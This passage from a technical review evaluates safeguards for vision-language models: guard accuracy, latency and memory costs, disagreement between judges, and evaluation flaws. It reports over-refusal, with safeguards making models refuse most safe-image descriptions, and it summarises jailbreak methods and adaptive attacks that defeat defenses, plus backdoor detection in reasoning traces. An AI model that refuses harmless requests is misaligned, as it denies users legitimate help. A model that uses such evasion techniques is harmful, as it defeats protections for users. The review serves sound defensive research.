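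SingGuard has three modes. The fast mode gives a label and names the rule. The slow mode gives a provisional label, checks every rule and then gives a final answer. The hybrid mode starts with the provisional label and calculates how confident the guard is:

confidence = p(label) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the guard assigns a probability of 0.72 to "unsafe" and 0.08 to "safe", its confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. It stops there if the threshold is 0.85 but goes on to reason if the threshold is 0.95.

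A model that starts with a label may use its reasoning only to defend that label. In reinforcement learning, the team therefore rewarded only the final answer and excluded the first token from the update. The reward is 0.8 for the right verdict and 0.2 for the right rule. The reinforcement stage as a whole improved the slow mode on images and on changed rules, but the main comparisons don't isolate the effect of excluding the first token.

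Comparing the modes also directly tests the effect of reasoning within one trained guard. Switching from fast to slow mode raised the average F1 score from 90.60% to 91.19% on images and from 90.20% to 90.95% on text with images, but lowered it slightly on text responses. Reasoning helped most when the rules changed, raising accuracy from 71.95% to 74.15%. The hybrid mode kept most of these gains in a small fraction of the slow mode's time.

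New rules remain hard to enforce. When a rule prohibited content that the default rules allowed, the slow mode caught 57% of violations, compared with 38% for an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B given the same rules. An operator who adds a rule should test it before relying on it.

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written reasoning with a program. Its system, GUARDEN, breaks each rule into yes-or-no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". If a rule requires a harness near a roof edge unless there is a guardrail, the program reports a violation when a worker is near the edge without a harness and there is no guardrail. Separate tools find the objects, read any text and estimate distances, and the program combines the results.

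GUARDEN averaged 78.7% F1 when judging photographs under food, building, advertising and social media rules. The same vision-language model scored 51.9% when it had the rules only as text in its prompt. GUARDEN's stated reasons determine its verdict, so a reviewer can trace a mistake to a particular statement. The tests covered rule violations in images, but not jailbreaks or conversations.

### Why a high F1 score doesn't mean resistance to attack

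Bai and colleagues also built a benchmark, SingGuard-Bench, with separate sets of ordinary and attack examples. The attacks include typographic attacks, role-play, and requests whose text and image each look harmless but are harmful together. The table gives percentages. LLaVAShield is a guard designed for conversations with several turns.

| Guard | Ordinary, recall | Ordinary, F1 | Attack, recall | Attack, precision | Attack, F1 |
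|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 92.49 | 95.88 | 37.13 | 79.96 | 50.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.75 | 79.93 | 68.02 | 91.27 | 77.95 |
| LLaVAShield | 99.71 | 95.02 | 97.74 | 58.87 | 73.48 |
| SingGuard-2B | 98.63 | 98.99 | 92.05 | 91.23 | 91.64 |
| SingGuard-4B | 96.92 | 98.33 | 67.30 | 84.47 | 74.91 |
| SingGuard-8B | 99.58 | 99.43 | 91.69 | 89.27 | 90.46 |

A guard model's score on ordinary requests was a poor predictor of how well it caught attacks. Between GuardReasoner-VL-7B and Llama Guard 4, the model with the higher score on ordinary requests caught barely half as many attacks as the other. Even within one family, SingGuard-2B and SingGuard-4B differ by less than a point on ordinary requests but by almost 17 points on attacks.

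SingGuard's own results on attacks are probably flattering. Its developers created the benchmark, and they used similar methods to generate attacks for its training.

An F1 score summarizes a guard's performance on a fixed mix of examples, but an attacker can choose the kind that works best. Suppose a test has ten equally common kinds of harmful request, and a guard catches every request of nine kinds, misses every request of the tenth, and raises no false alarms. Its recall is 90% and its F1 score is 94.7%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets past it every time.

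Some test sets also give high scores to guards that flag too much. VLSBench consists of harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. LLaVAShield scored 99.39% on it and SingGuard-8B 96.68%, while Llama Guard 4 scored 11.60%. But on SingGuard-Bench's images alone, LLaVAShield's precision was 34.38%. Its precision and recall together imply that it flagged about 68% of the harmless images, many of which show sensitive subjects such as medicine or art. LLaVAShield catches most attacks, but it flags too much harmless content for most general assistants.

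A guard can also share weaknesses with the model it protects, because it is usually a vision-language model too. Suppose the guard misses 10% of attacks and the target model complies with 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% of attacks get past both, but as many as 10% do if the same disguises fool both. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that OpenAI's Moderation API almost never detected and that had a high success rate on models behind GuardReasoner-VL.

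## How much time and compute do the safeguards add?

In published timings, safeguards add between 0.05 and about 4 seconds to a harmless request. A flagged request can take several times as long as an ordinary one because some safeguards make the model write its answer again. Most requests to an ordinary assistant are harmless, so routine checks usually add more total time and compute than rewrites do.

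### What each safeguard adds

A model reads its prompt all at once but writes its output one token at a time. A long instruction in the prompt therefore adds little time, while a second answer can take as long as the first. In the table, a "pass" means a model reads its input and writes some text, and a "score" means it only rates its input.

| Safeguard | Added to a harmless request | Added to a flagged request | Extra models in memory |
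|---|---|---|---|
| AdaShield, static | About 80 prompt tokens | The same | None |
| AdaShield, adaptive | 1 CLIP lookup | 1 CLIP lookup and an instruction in the prompt | CLIP |
| ECSO | 1 short pass (self-check) | 3 passes (self-check, description, second answer) | None |
| ETA | 2 scores (image, draft) | 2 scores, then 5 scored candidates per sentence | CLIP and an 8-billion-parameter reward model |
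| EchoSafe | 1 CLIP lookup, up to 150 words of lessons, and 1 pass after the answer | The same | CLIP |
| IGSR | 1 helper pass and a list of intents, which the target model restates | The same | 4-billion-parameter helper |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 1 helper pass and an advisory in the prompt | The same | 7-billion-parameter helper |
| MLLM-Protector | 1 score (answer) | 1 score and a rewrite | A detector and a rewriter |
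| SafeThink | 1 score per reasoning step | The same, plus 3 scored candidates per failed step | 8-billion-parameter guard |
| SafeSteer | 1 extra reading of the prompt | The same, plus a short safety opening | A small classifier |
| GuardReasoner-VL, on requests | 1 pass of about 210 tokens | The same, but the target model need not answer | 3- or 7-billion-parameter guard |

The figure for static AdaShield is an estimate from the 66-word instruction that Ghosal and colleagues print.

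Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Ding and colleagues used ETA to protect LLaVA-1.5-7B. At two bytes per parameter, LLaVA takes up about 14 gigabytes and ETA's reward model another 16, so the safeguard more than doubles the memory needed.

### Average cost and worst case

For a method like ECSO, which checks every draft but redoes only the flagged ones, the average time depends on the share of requests it flags, f:

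average time = answer + check + f × (description + second answer)

As an illustration, suppose the model takes 8 s to answer and the check takes 0.5 s, and a flagged request needs another 3 s for the description and 8 s for the second answer. The average time per request is then about 8.6 s if the check flags 1.2% of requests and 14 s if it flags half of them, compared with 8 s without the safeguard.

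Either way, each flagged request takes 19.5 s, so a user whose harmless question sets off a false alarm waits that long even if the average is low. Someone who deliberately sends requests that trigger the check can more than double the work for each one.

A helper that reads every request delays every answer, whether or not the request is suspicious. If it adds 3 s each time, every answer takes 11 s. With these numbers, checking first is faster on average as long as the check flags fewer than about 23% of requests.

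### Timings on harmless requests

Dong and colleagues timed IGSR on MM-Vet, whose questions are all harmless. The figures are average seconds per request.

| Target model | No defense | IGSR | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.68 | 16.12 | 3.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 15.45 | 18.45 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 13.30 | 16.95 | 3.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.24 | 16.20 | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.50 | 13.25 | 1.75 |
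| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.81 | 15.48 | 1.67 |

A 12% to 27% increase in response time is noticeable but probably acceptable for a model that already takes more than ten seconds. It would be much harder to accept in a product that normally answers in one second.

The individual figures are not reliable to two decimal places, because response times for a model run on a provider's servers vary with network delays and with how busy those servers are. On MMMU, a test with questions from many academic subjects, IGSR added only 0.58 s to GPT-4o's time. The helper has to write its list before GPT-4o can start, so either the helper worked far faster on that test or GPT-4o happened to respond more quickly.

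On GPT-4o, Dong and colleagues also measured 16.28 s with AdaShield and 16.57 s with MLLM-Protector. The three safeguards differ by less than half a second, which is too little to choose between them. AdaShield's result is surprising because GPT-4o shouldn't take 3.6 s to read a paragraph in the prompt. The instruction may have made GPT-4o write longer answers, or the team may not have timed the original method.

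Ding and colleagues compared ETA with ECSO on two tests of ordinary visual questions, using two older models that took only 0.22 to 0.52 s per answer. ETA added 0.05 to 0.14 s, and ECSO added 0.16 to 0.92 s. They say ECSO added more time because its self-check flagged too many harmless answers, which were then rewritten needlessly.

That explanation doesn't fit LLaVA-1.5-7B well. ECSO added 0.25 s per answer on MMBench, but Gou and colleagues found that LLaVA flagged at most 1.3% of harmless answers on similar tests. At that rate, each rewrite would have to take about 19 s to account for the delay. The self-check is a likelier cause because it requires a full extra pass through the target model. An undefended answer took 0.23 s, so another short pass could easily add about as much. ETA avoids this because its two scorers don't generate text.

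### Why attack prompts give misleading timings

A refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer, so a safeguard can make a model faster on attacks while slowing it down on everything else. Zeng and colleagues measured both effects on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures are average seconds per response. ASTRA and SCANS are two other methods that steer the model's activations.

| Defense | Harmful requests | Harmless requests (MM-Vet) |
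|---|---|---|
| None | 4.26 | 1.71 |
| SafeSteer | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| ASTRA | 6.05 | 2.52 |
| SCANS | 8.34 | 2.27 |
| ETA | 20.45 | 4.27 |

SafeSteer took 43% less time on harmful requests but 20% more on harmless ones, and an operator would need to allow for that increase. ETA writes five candidates for each sentence, so it is unsurprising that it took nearly five times as long as the undefended model on harmful requests.

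*SafeRI* (2026) describes a similar effect. On a set of harmful requests, an always-on safety module cut the average time from 7.53 to 5.02 s because its answers were short. The selective version, which checks for danger as the model writes and turns the module on only when needed, took 8.93 s. Its answers were also shorter than the undefended model's, but the constant checking took more time than this saved.

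This makes SafeThink's low overhead hard to interpret. Ghosal and colleagues timed it on five reasoning models with 100 prompts from JailbreakV-28K, using one RTX A6000 graphics card. Without the defense, the models took 6.7 to 8.7 s, and SafeThink added between 0.11 s (LlamaV-o1) and 0.64 s (LLaVA-CoT). Many of those traces probably ended early in a refusal, and the time saved would have offset some of the time spent on monitoring. Harmless requests don't get that saving, but the monitor still has to score every step.

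Leaving out the reasoning saves time, but how much depends on the model. ZeroThink cut LLaVA-CoT's time from 8.68 to 2.81 seconds, but R1-Onevision's only from 7.62 to 6.69 seconds. Ghosal and colleagues found that leaving out the reasoning also lowered accuracy on MathVista.

### The price of a guard's reasoning

Liu, Zhai and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL generates an average of 208 tokens per decision, and its Eco version 180. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens per second, a decision would take about 4.2 seconds with the standard version and 3.6 seconds with Eco, whose F1 score is about one point lower.

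Shortening a guard's reasoning can save much of the time it adds. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites a test of text guards by Sreedhar and colleagues in which unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to the guard's time, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%.

A guard can also skip the reasoning and only predict a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard of this kind. It detected harmful responses better than a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard while using about 1/150 of the compute. This gap is plausible because a guard that writes 200 tokens runs about 200 times, while predicting a label takes one run. Since reasoning adds only a point or two to a well-trained guard's score, a label-only guard looks like the better default for routine screening.

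SingGuard's hybrid mode falls between these designs, because it reasons only when its quick label is uncertain:

average time = fast label + share of uncertain requests × reasoning

If a guard takes 0.1 s to label each request and another 4 s to reason about the one in ten it is uncertain about, it takes 0.5 s per request on average. Saving time this way depends on the guard's confidence being accurate, because it never reasons about a disguised attack that it confidently labels "safe".

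### Working in parallel

Some checks can run while the user would be waiting anyway. For example, a system can generate the answer while a guard model screens the request, then hold the answer back until the guard has finished. If the answer takes 8 s and the guard takes 4 s, the user waits 8 s instead of 12 s. This requires enough hardware to run both models at once, and it wastes the target model's work whenever the guard blocks the request.

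ETA can score the image while the target model writes its draft, because the image score doesn't depend on the draft. A system with spare capacity can also generate ETA's five candidates, or SafeThink's three, in parallel. EchoSafe writes its lesson after the user has the answer, so that step uses compute without adding to the wait.

Other steps have to run in order. With IGSR and VLMGuard-R1, the target model can't begin until it has the helper's text. ECSO has to wait for a draft before checking it. It could describe the image in advance, but nearly all of those descriptions would go unused on ordinary traffic.

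### Screening text as it appears

Many chat services stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it. A guard that needs the complete answer prevents this. Suppose the first words would normally appear after 0.5 s and the whole answer takes 8 s. A 0.5 s check at the end adds only 0.5 s to the total time, but it delays the first words from 0.5 s to 8.5 s. If the guard reasons for 4 s, the first words appear after 12 s.

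One solution is to check each sentence of the answer and release it once it passes. If the model takes about 8 s to write a ten-sentence answer, it finishes a sentence about every 0.8 s. A label-only guard that takes 0.05 s per check would delay each sentence only slightly. A reasoning guard that takes 4 s per check would need 40 s to check the whole answer.

ResponseGuard checks an answer as it is generated, reading the image, the request and the answer so far. It stopped most harmful answers before they were complete. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the guard reacts, because the opening of a harmful answer may look harmless. This problem is worse when a service displays text before checking it, since the user may have already read a harmful sentence by the time the service deletes it.

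Reasoning models allow more time for checks. If the service hides the reasoning trace, a guard can screen it while the user waits for the answer to begin, so only the last check adds delay.

### Long reasoning traces

Monitoring can become expensive when the trace is long. A monitor that rereads the whole trace after each step reads the early steps again and again. For n steps of s tokens each, the total it reads is

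s × n × (n + 1) / 2

A monitor that rereads the whole trace after each 50-token step processes 2,750 tokens over 10 steps and 252,500 over 100 steps, so a trace ten times as long requires about 92 times as much reading. The monitor can avoid most of this by storing its earlier computation in a key-value cache and processing only the new tokens.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (October 2026) reports timings for three ways to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The timings also apply to other checks on a trace. Generation took 4.91 s on average. The paper's own method, InertiaGuard, reuses the target model's cache. It added 0.81 s and needed no extra graphics processors (GPUs). A separate text monitor, which reasons before it judges, added 1.42 s and needed two more GPUs. A vision-language monitor added 0.14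 s but needed four.

The fastest check therefore needed the most hardware. The comparison somewhat overstates the hardware that separate monitors need, because the study ran one request at a time, which left the monitors' GPUs idle for most of each run. In a busy service, one monitor could check traces from many copies of the target model.

The slowest undefended model in any of these timings averaged about 15 s per response. Reasoning models can take minutes on a hard problem, and these results don't show how much time or compute step-by-step monitoring would add to responses that long.

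### Why seconds from different papers can't be ranked

ETA added 0.05 s per harmless request to LLaVA-1.5-7B in one of Ding and colleagues' tests, but 2.56 s, about 50 times as much, in Zeng and colleagues' test.

Several differences could contribute. Ding and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which need very short answers, while MM-Vet's questions are open-ended. They also ran their tests on an RTX A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of memory, while Zeng and colleagues used an RTX 4090, which has 24. The target and reward models together need about 30 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so Zeng and colleagues may have had to compress a model or move parts of it in and out of memory, which could slow ETA down considerably.

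The serving software also affects measured times. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* warns against comparing its times with those of Sreedhar and colleagues, who used eight GPUs and processed requests in batches.

Percentage increases in running time are hard to compare across models, because they depend on how slow the target model was to begin with. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a defense built around a harmfulness detector added 17.6% to the running time of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 9.4% to that of the 30-billion-parameter version. The paper attributes the smaller percentage to the detector's nearly constant overhead, but the added time rose from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds.

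An operator choosing between safeguards should time them on the same hardware with the same requests, and measure harmless requests separately from attacks.

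## How much of the measured protection is real?

Safeguards stop many harmful answers, but published scores often overstate how well they work. A model may score well because it also refuses harmless requests, or because the judge mistakes an apology for a refusal. Most tests also use attacks that predate the defense, while a real attacker can study the defense and adapt to it.

### Refusing to describe a safe picture

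A test that contains only harmful requests can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. Guo and colleagues therefore asked models running the static version of AdaShield to describe safe images from VLGuard and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions reworded to remove the harmful content. The table shows by how many percentage points AdaShield raised the refusal rate.

| Model | Describing a safe image | Answering a harmless question |
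|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.92 | 36.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.96 | 21.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 65.23 | 91.78 |
| InternVL2-8B | 60.76 | 26.31 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B went from refusing at most 3% of the image descriptions to refusing about 97% or more. The results for questions are harder to interpret, because some of the reworded questions refer to an image that is no longer there, and a model can reasonably decline to answer them.

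Retraining caused the same problem. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety refused to describe safe images more often than the original did, by about 79 and 84 percentage points.

The AdaShield figures may overstate how much protection the AdaShield paragraph would give if it came before the request. Guo and colleagues put it after the request, because some models don't let users change the system prompt. The paragraph ends by telling the model to carry out the following instructions, but in that position none follow, which may have caused some extra refusals.

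Prompt order is unlikely to explain everything, though. In the EchoSafe tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 68.9% of harmless requests with AdaShield, down from 99.9% without it. ECSO, which intervenes only when the model flags its own draft as unsafe, rarely raised false alarms in its developers' tests.

### More cautious, or better at spotting danger?

A useful safeguard should make a model refuse unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with two benchmarks in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*. MSSBench pairs the same innocent question with a safe scene and an unsafe one, such as "How do I run faster?" with a park and with the edge of a cliff. MOSSBench contains only harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, such as a question about an ordinary parade that looks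 a little like a riot.

The table gives percentages for two models. The MSSBench columns cover the benchmark's chat questions, and the average is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Model and defense | Safe scenes answered | Unsafe scenes refused | Average | MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, none | 99.50 | 2.50 | 51.00 | 7.33 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, AdaShield (adaptive) | 85.81 | 16.19 | 51.00 | 27.00 |
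| LLaVA-1.6-7B, Defensive Prompt Patch | 71.07 | 32.27 | 51.67 | 32.67 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, SafeCoDe | 97.32 | 30.10 | 63.71 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, none | 95.25 | 12.77 | 54.01 | 23.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, AdaShield (adaptive) | 81.74 | 31.83 | 56.78 | 37.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Defensive Prompt Patch | 70.95 | 55.43 | 63.19 | 37.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, SafeCoDe | 93.98 | 36.96 | 65.47 | 6.33 |

A model that ignores the picture and randomly refuses a share r of all requests answers 1 − r of the safe ones and refuses r of the unsafe ones. The average of these two rates is 50% for any r, so only a score above 50% shows that the model can tell safe scenes from unsafe ones.

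By this measure, AdaShield gave LLaVA no real protection. LLaVA's refusal rate on unsafe requests rose by 13.69 points, but its answer rate on safe requests fell by the same amount, so the average didn't change. On Qwen3-VL-32B, AdaShield gained 19 points on unsafe scenes and lost 13.5 on safe ones, so a small part of the benefit was real. The Defensive Prompt Patch did much better on Qwen, though the model then refused more than a third of the harmless MOSSBench requests.

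Another experiment suggests why instructions work poorly here. When Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced every picture with a blank one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 7.33% of the unsafe chat requests, the same share as before. If a model's refusals don't depend on the picture, a warning can make it more cautious but can't easily direct that caution to the right scenes.

Their own method, SafeCoDe, tries to make refusals depend on the picture. It works on the scores that the model gives each possible next token:

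1. The system adds random noise to the image until objects are hard to recognize. The model then scores the next token once with the real image and once with the noisy one.
2. SafeCoDe subtracts a fraction α of the second score from the first:

   new score = score(real image) − α × score(noisy image)

Tokens that score high because of the image keep a high score, while tokens the model would have produced anyway lose some of theirs. A separate judge model then uses the request, the image and a caption to classify the situation as safe or unsafe. SafeCoDe raises the scores of tokens that begin a refusal if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe". It does this only for about the first five tokens, which usually determine whether the model helps.

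Removing either the judge's verdict or the comparison of images lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's overall MSSBench average, which also includes household-assistant tasks. The average fell from 64.96% to 56.87% without the verdict and to 57.61% without the comparison. Removing the comparison also raised refusals on MOSSBench from 6.33% to 10.69%.

These tests used GPT-4o as the judge, but the method doesn't depend on a stronger outside model. When Qwen served as its own judge, it averaged 62.99% on MSSBench and refused 7.67% of the MOSSBench requests. GPT-4o answering by itself averaged 53.27% and refused 22.67%.

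These results are good evidence that a safeguard can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. But Qwen with SafeCoDe still missed 63% of the unsafe chat requests, so the problem is far from solved. When the judge wrongly classifies a request as safe, the model is also less likely to refuse than it would be with no safeguard. The operator needs access to the model's token scores, and SafeCoDe made Qwen's responses take 15% to 24% longer.

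### Judges that disagree

Every attack success rate depends on a judge. A keyword judge searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A model judge is a language model that classifies the answer as harmful or not.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

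Suppose a keyword judge labels 80 of 100 answers harmful and a model judge labels 60 harmful. If their decisions were independent, both would label about 48 answers harmful (0.8 × 0.6) and about 8 safe (0.2 × 0.4), so they would agree on about 56 by chance. If they actually agree on 78, κ is (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.5. κ is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

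Guo and colleagues measured agreement (κ) between a keyword judge and Llama Guard for six models on four benchmarks. The 24 values ranged from −0.31 to 0.05, and 21 of them were negative. Agreement on MM-SafetyBench was worse than chance, with all six values at −0.15 or below, although the paper describes the results as chance agreement.

Two kinds of answer could explain the negative values. A keyword judge rates an answer that apologizes and then helps as safe, while a model judge rates it as harmful. A plain answer to a question about money or health has no refusal phrase, so the keyword judge counts it as a successful attack, but Llama Guard may pass it because some MM-SafetyBench topics fall outside its definition of harm. The κ values show that a defense could look strong under one judge and weak under the other, but they don't show which judge was right.

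Two model judges can also disagree. Weng and colleagues scored the same answers from six undefended models with GPT-4 and with a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, HADES was the most successful attack they tried, at 54.1%, compared with 44.5% for adding a blank image to a harmful request. With the classifier, HADES succeeded only 26.4% of the time and the blank image 39.9%. The choice of judge reversed which of the two attacks looked more dangerous, and so which defense an operator would want.

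Some of the disagreement comes from the test items. The items that VLGuard labels harmful include a request to name a brand of alcohol and say whether it is expensive, and another to identify the actors in a picture. Guo and colleagues consider both to pose minimal risk. A defense that refuses these requests scores as safer, though many people would call this over-refusal.

### An apology that passes for a defense

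Guo and colleagues also tested whether a keyword judge would detect a fake defense. They told three models to say "I'm sorry" *after* answering each question. The measured attack success rate on FigStep fell to zero for all three, from 65.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 50.2% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and 45.8% for InternVL2-8B.

The models still answered harmless questions. On MM-Vet, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to almost 100%, yet InternVL2's accuracy fell only slightly, and the other two models' accuracy fell a little more. A model can therefore get a perfect keyword score while answering every question. The experiment doesn't show how many of the FigStep answers were still harmful, because the instruction to apologize may also have prompted some real refusals.

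This matters for AdaShield, whose instruction also includes a fixed apology. But its effect on older models was mostly real, since a GPT recheck and the classifier used by Weng and colleagues both showed far fewer harmful answers.

The same flaw could inflate the over-refusal figures. If Guo and colleagues also counted those refusals by phrase, a model that apologized and then described the picture correctly would count as having refused.

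### Three judges with the same instructions

Newer studies mostly use model judges, so their results may depend on the model chosen. Dong and colleagues checked this for IGSR, their safeguard that lists a benign and a risky reading of each request. They rescored three target models on HADES with two more judges. The table shows how many percentage points IGSR added to the defense success rate under each judge.

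| Target model | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-EUREKA-InternVL | 10.20 | 10.05 | 9.35 |
| GPT-4o | 8.67 | 8.35 | 7.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 5.99 | 6.30 | 5.00 |

The judges never differ by more than 1.3 points, so the gains on this test don't come from a quirk of GPT-4o. This result doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who compared a model judge with a keyword judge.

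It also doesn't rule out a mistake that all three judges share. Dong and colleagues gave them the same instructions, which include a category for answers that are safe because they contain a warning. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 refuse, 10 comply openly, and 30 give a warning followed by harmful help. If all three judges put those 30 in the warning category, each classifies 90% of the answers as safe, and κ between them is 1. A stricter human reader would classify only 60% as safe. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they may miss the same subtle dangers even with different instructions.

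Judges with similar totals can also disagree about individual answers. If two judges each mark 20 of 100 answers as unsafe but have none of those answers in common, both report 80% safe. They agree on only 60 answers, fewer than the 68 expected by chance, so κ is −0.25. Dong and colleagues report each judge's totals but not how often the judges agreed on individual answers.

People have to read some of the answers to find errors like these. A judge's mistakes can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. When Dong and colleagues read supposed failures of IGSR by hand, they found that most contained refusals.

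### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, most of them published before the defense under test. Its results are a fair guide to how a safeguard handles people who copy known jailbreaks, but a much weaker guide to how it handles someone who changes an attack after it fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed attacks with attacks tailored to each of 12 language model defenses. The tailored attacks, refined with considerable computation, got past all 12. Human testers also succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The study did not test the image safeguards described here, so its evidence is indirect, but it is a strong reason to doubt a low attack success rate measured only with fixed attacks.

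Adaptive tests of multimodal defenses are fewer and smaller. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tried two attacks on ECSO's checking step with GPT-4o-mini. The better one, which used the misleading images described earlier, succeeded 24% of the time on one kind of disguised request, still far below the undefended rate. On another kind, neither attack made much difference. The two attacks combined did worse, succeeding only 2% of the time, because the pushy wording led the model to refuse.

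That is mildly encouraging for ECSO, but the test was small. With 12 successes in 50 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues say the test shows only that the defense is not trivial to bypass, not that it is robust.

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) describes a much stronger attacker. This model, trained to attack, succeeded about 80% of the time against three leading commercial models and remained effective against representative defenses.

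An attacker doesn't need a new attack and can pick the known one that a defense handles worst. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) compared 13 defenses, including ECSO, AdaShield and GuardReasoner-VL, against four attack methods on three models, and found that protection varied widely. An average over attacks hides how a defense performs against the worst one. GuardReasoner-VL, for example, had a low detection rate on disguised requests, even though nobody had tailored those attacks to it.

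### Old attacks on new models

Fixed attacks also become less effective as models improve. FigStep, a 2023 attack, succeeded 85% of the time against CogVLM in tests published in March 2024, and AdaShield cut that to zero. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, from September 2026, FigStep succeeded only 28.0% of the time against an undefended Qwen3-VL-2B and 17.5% against Kimi-VL-A3B.

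AdaShield lowered those rates to 15.0% and 9.8%, and ECSO lowered them to 18.5% and 12.5%. The safeguards therefore removed 29% to 46% of the successful attacks, rather than nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and judges. Still, a safeguard can't prevent failures that a model no longer makes, and an operator shouldn't expect the large reductions reported in 2024 on a current model.

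A low starting rate doesn't prove that a model is safe either. FigStep has been public for three years, so developers may have trained their models on similar examples. A model trained this way could refuse FigStep prompts but fail on an unfamiliar attack. Guo and colleagues expect researchers to keep publishing benchmarks, defending against them completely and then having to build new ones.

### What a convincing test would contain

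The first requirement is to pair every harmful request with a harmless one that has similar wording or a similar picture. The results should give the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. General tests such as MM-Vet can't replace these harmless requests, because few of their questions look dangerous.

The test should also use several judges with differently worded instructions and report how often they give the same answer the same verdict. People should then read a random sample of answers, including some that the judges called safe and some from the undefended model. If they check only the safeguard's apparent failures, their corrections can only raise its score.

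The attackers should know how the defense works and have enough time and computing power to exploit that knowledge. Testers should report how many attempts the attackers made. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as almost 6%, compared with about 0.6% after 500 failures.

Evaluations should test safeguards on current models, including models that write a reasoning trace, and the judges should check the trace if users can see it. Evaluations should also measure speed on ordinary traffic, since attacks that end in a short refusal make a safeguard look faster than it is.

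None of the studies described so far does all of this. Liu, Xu and colleagues included look-alikes but no adaptive attackers. Dong and colleagues used three judges and read some answers themselves, but only those that counted as failures. Zhang, Guan and colleagues adapted their attacks, but only on one model.
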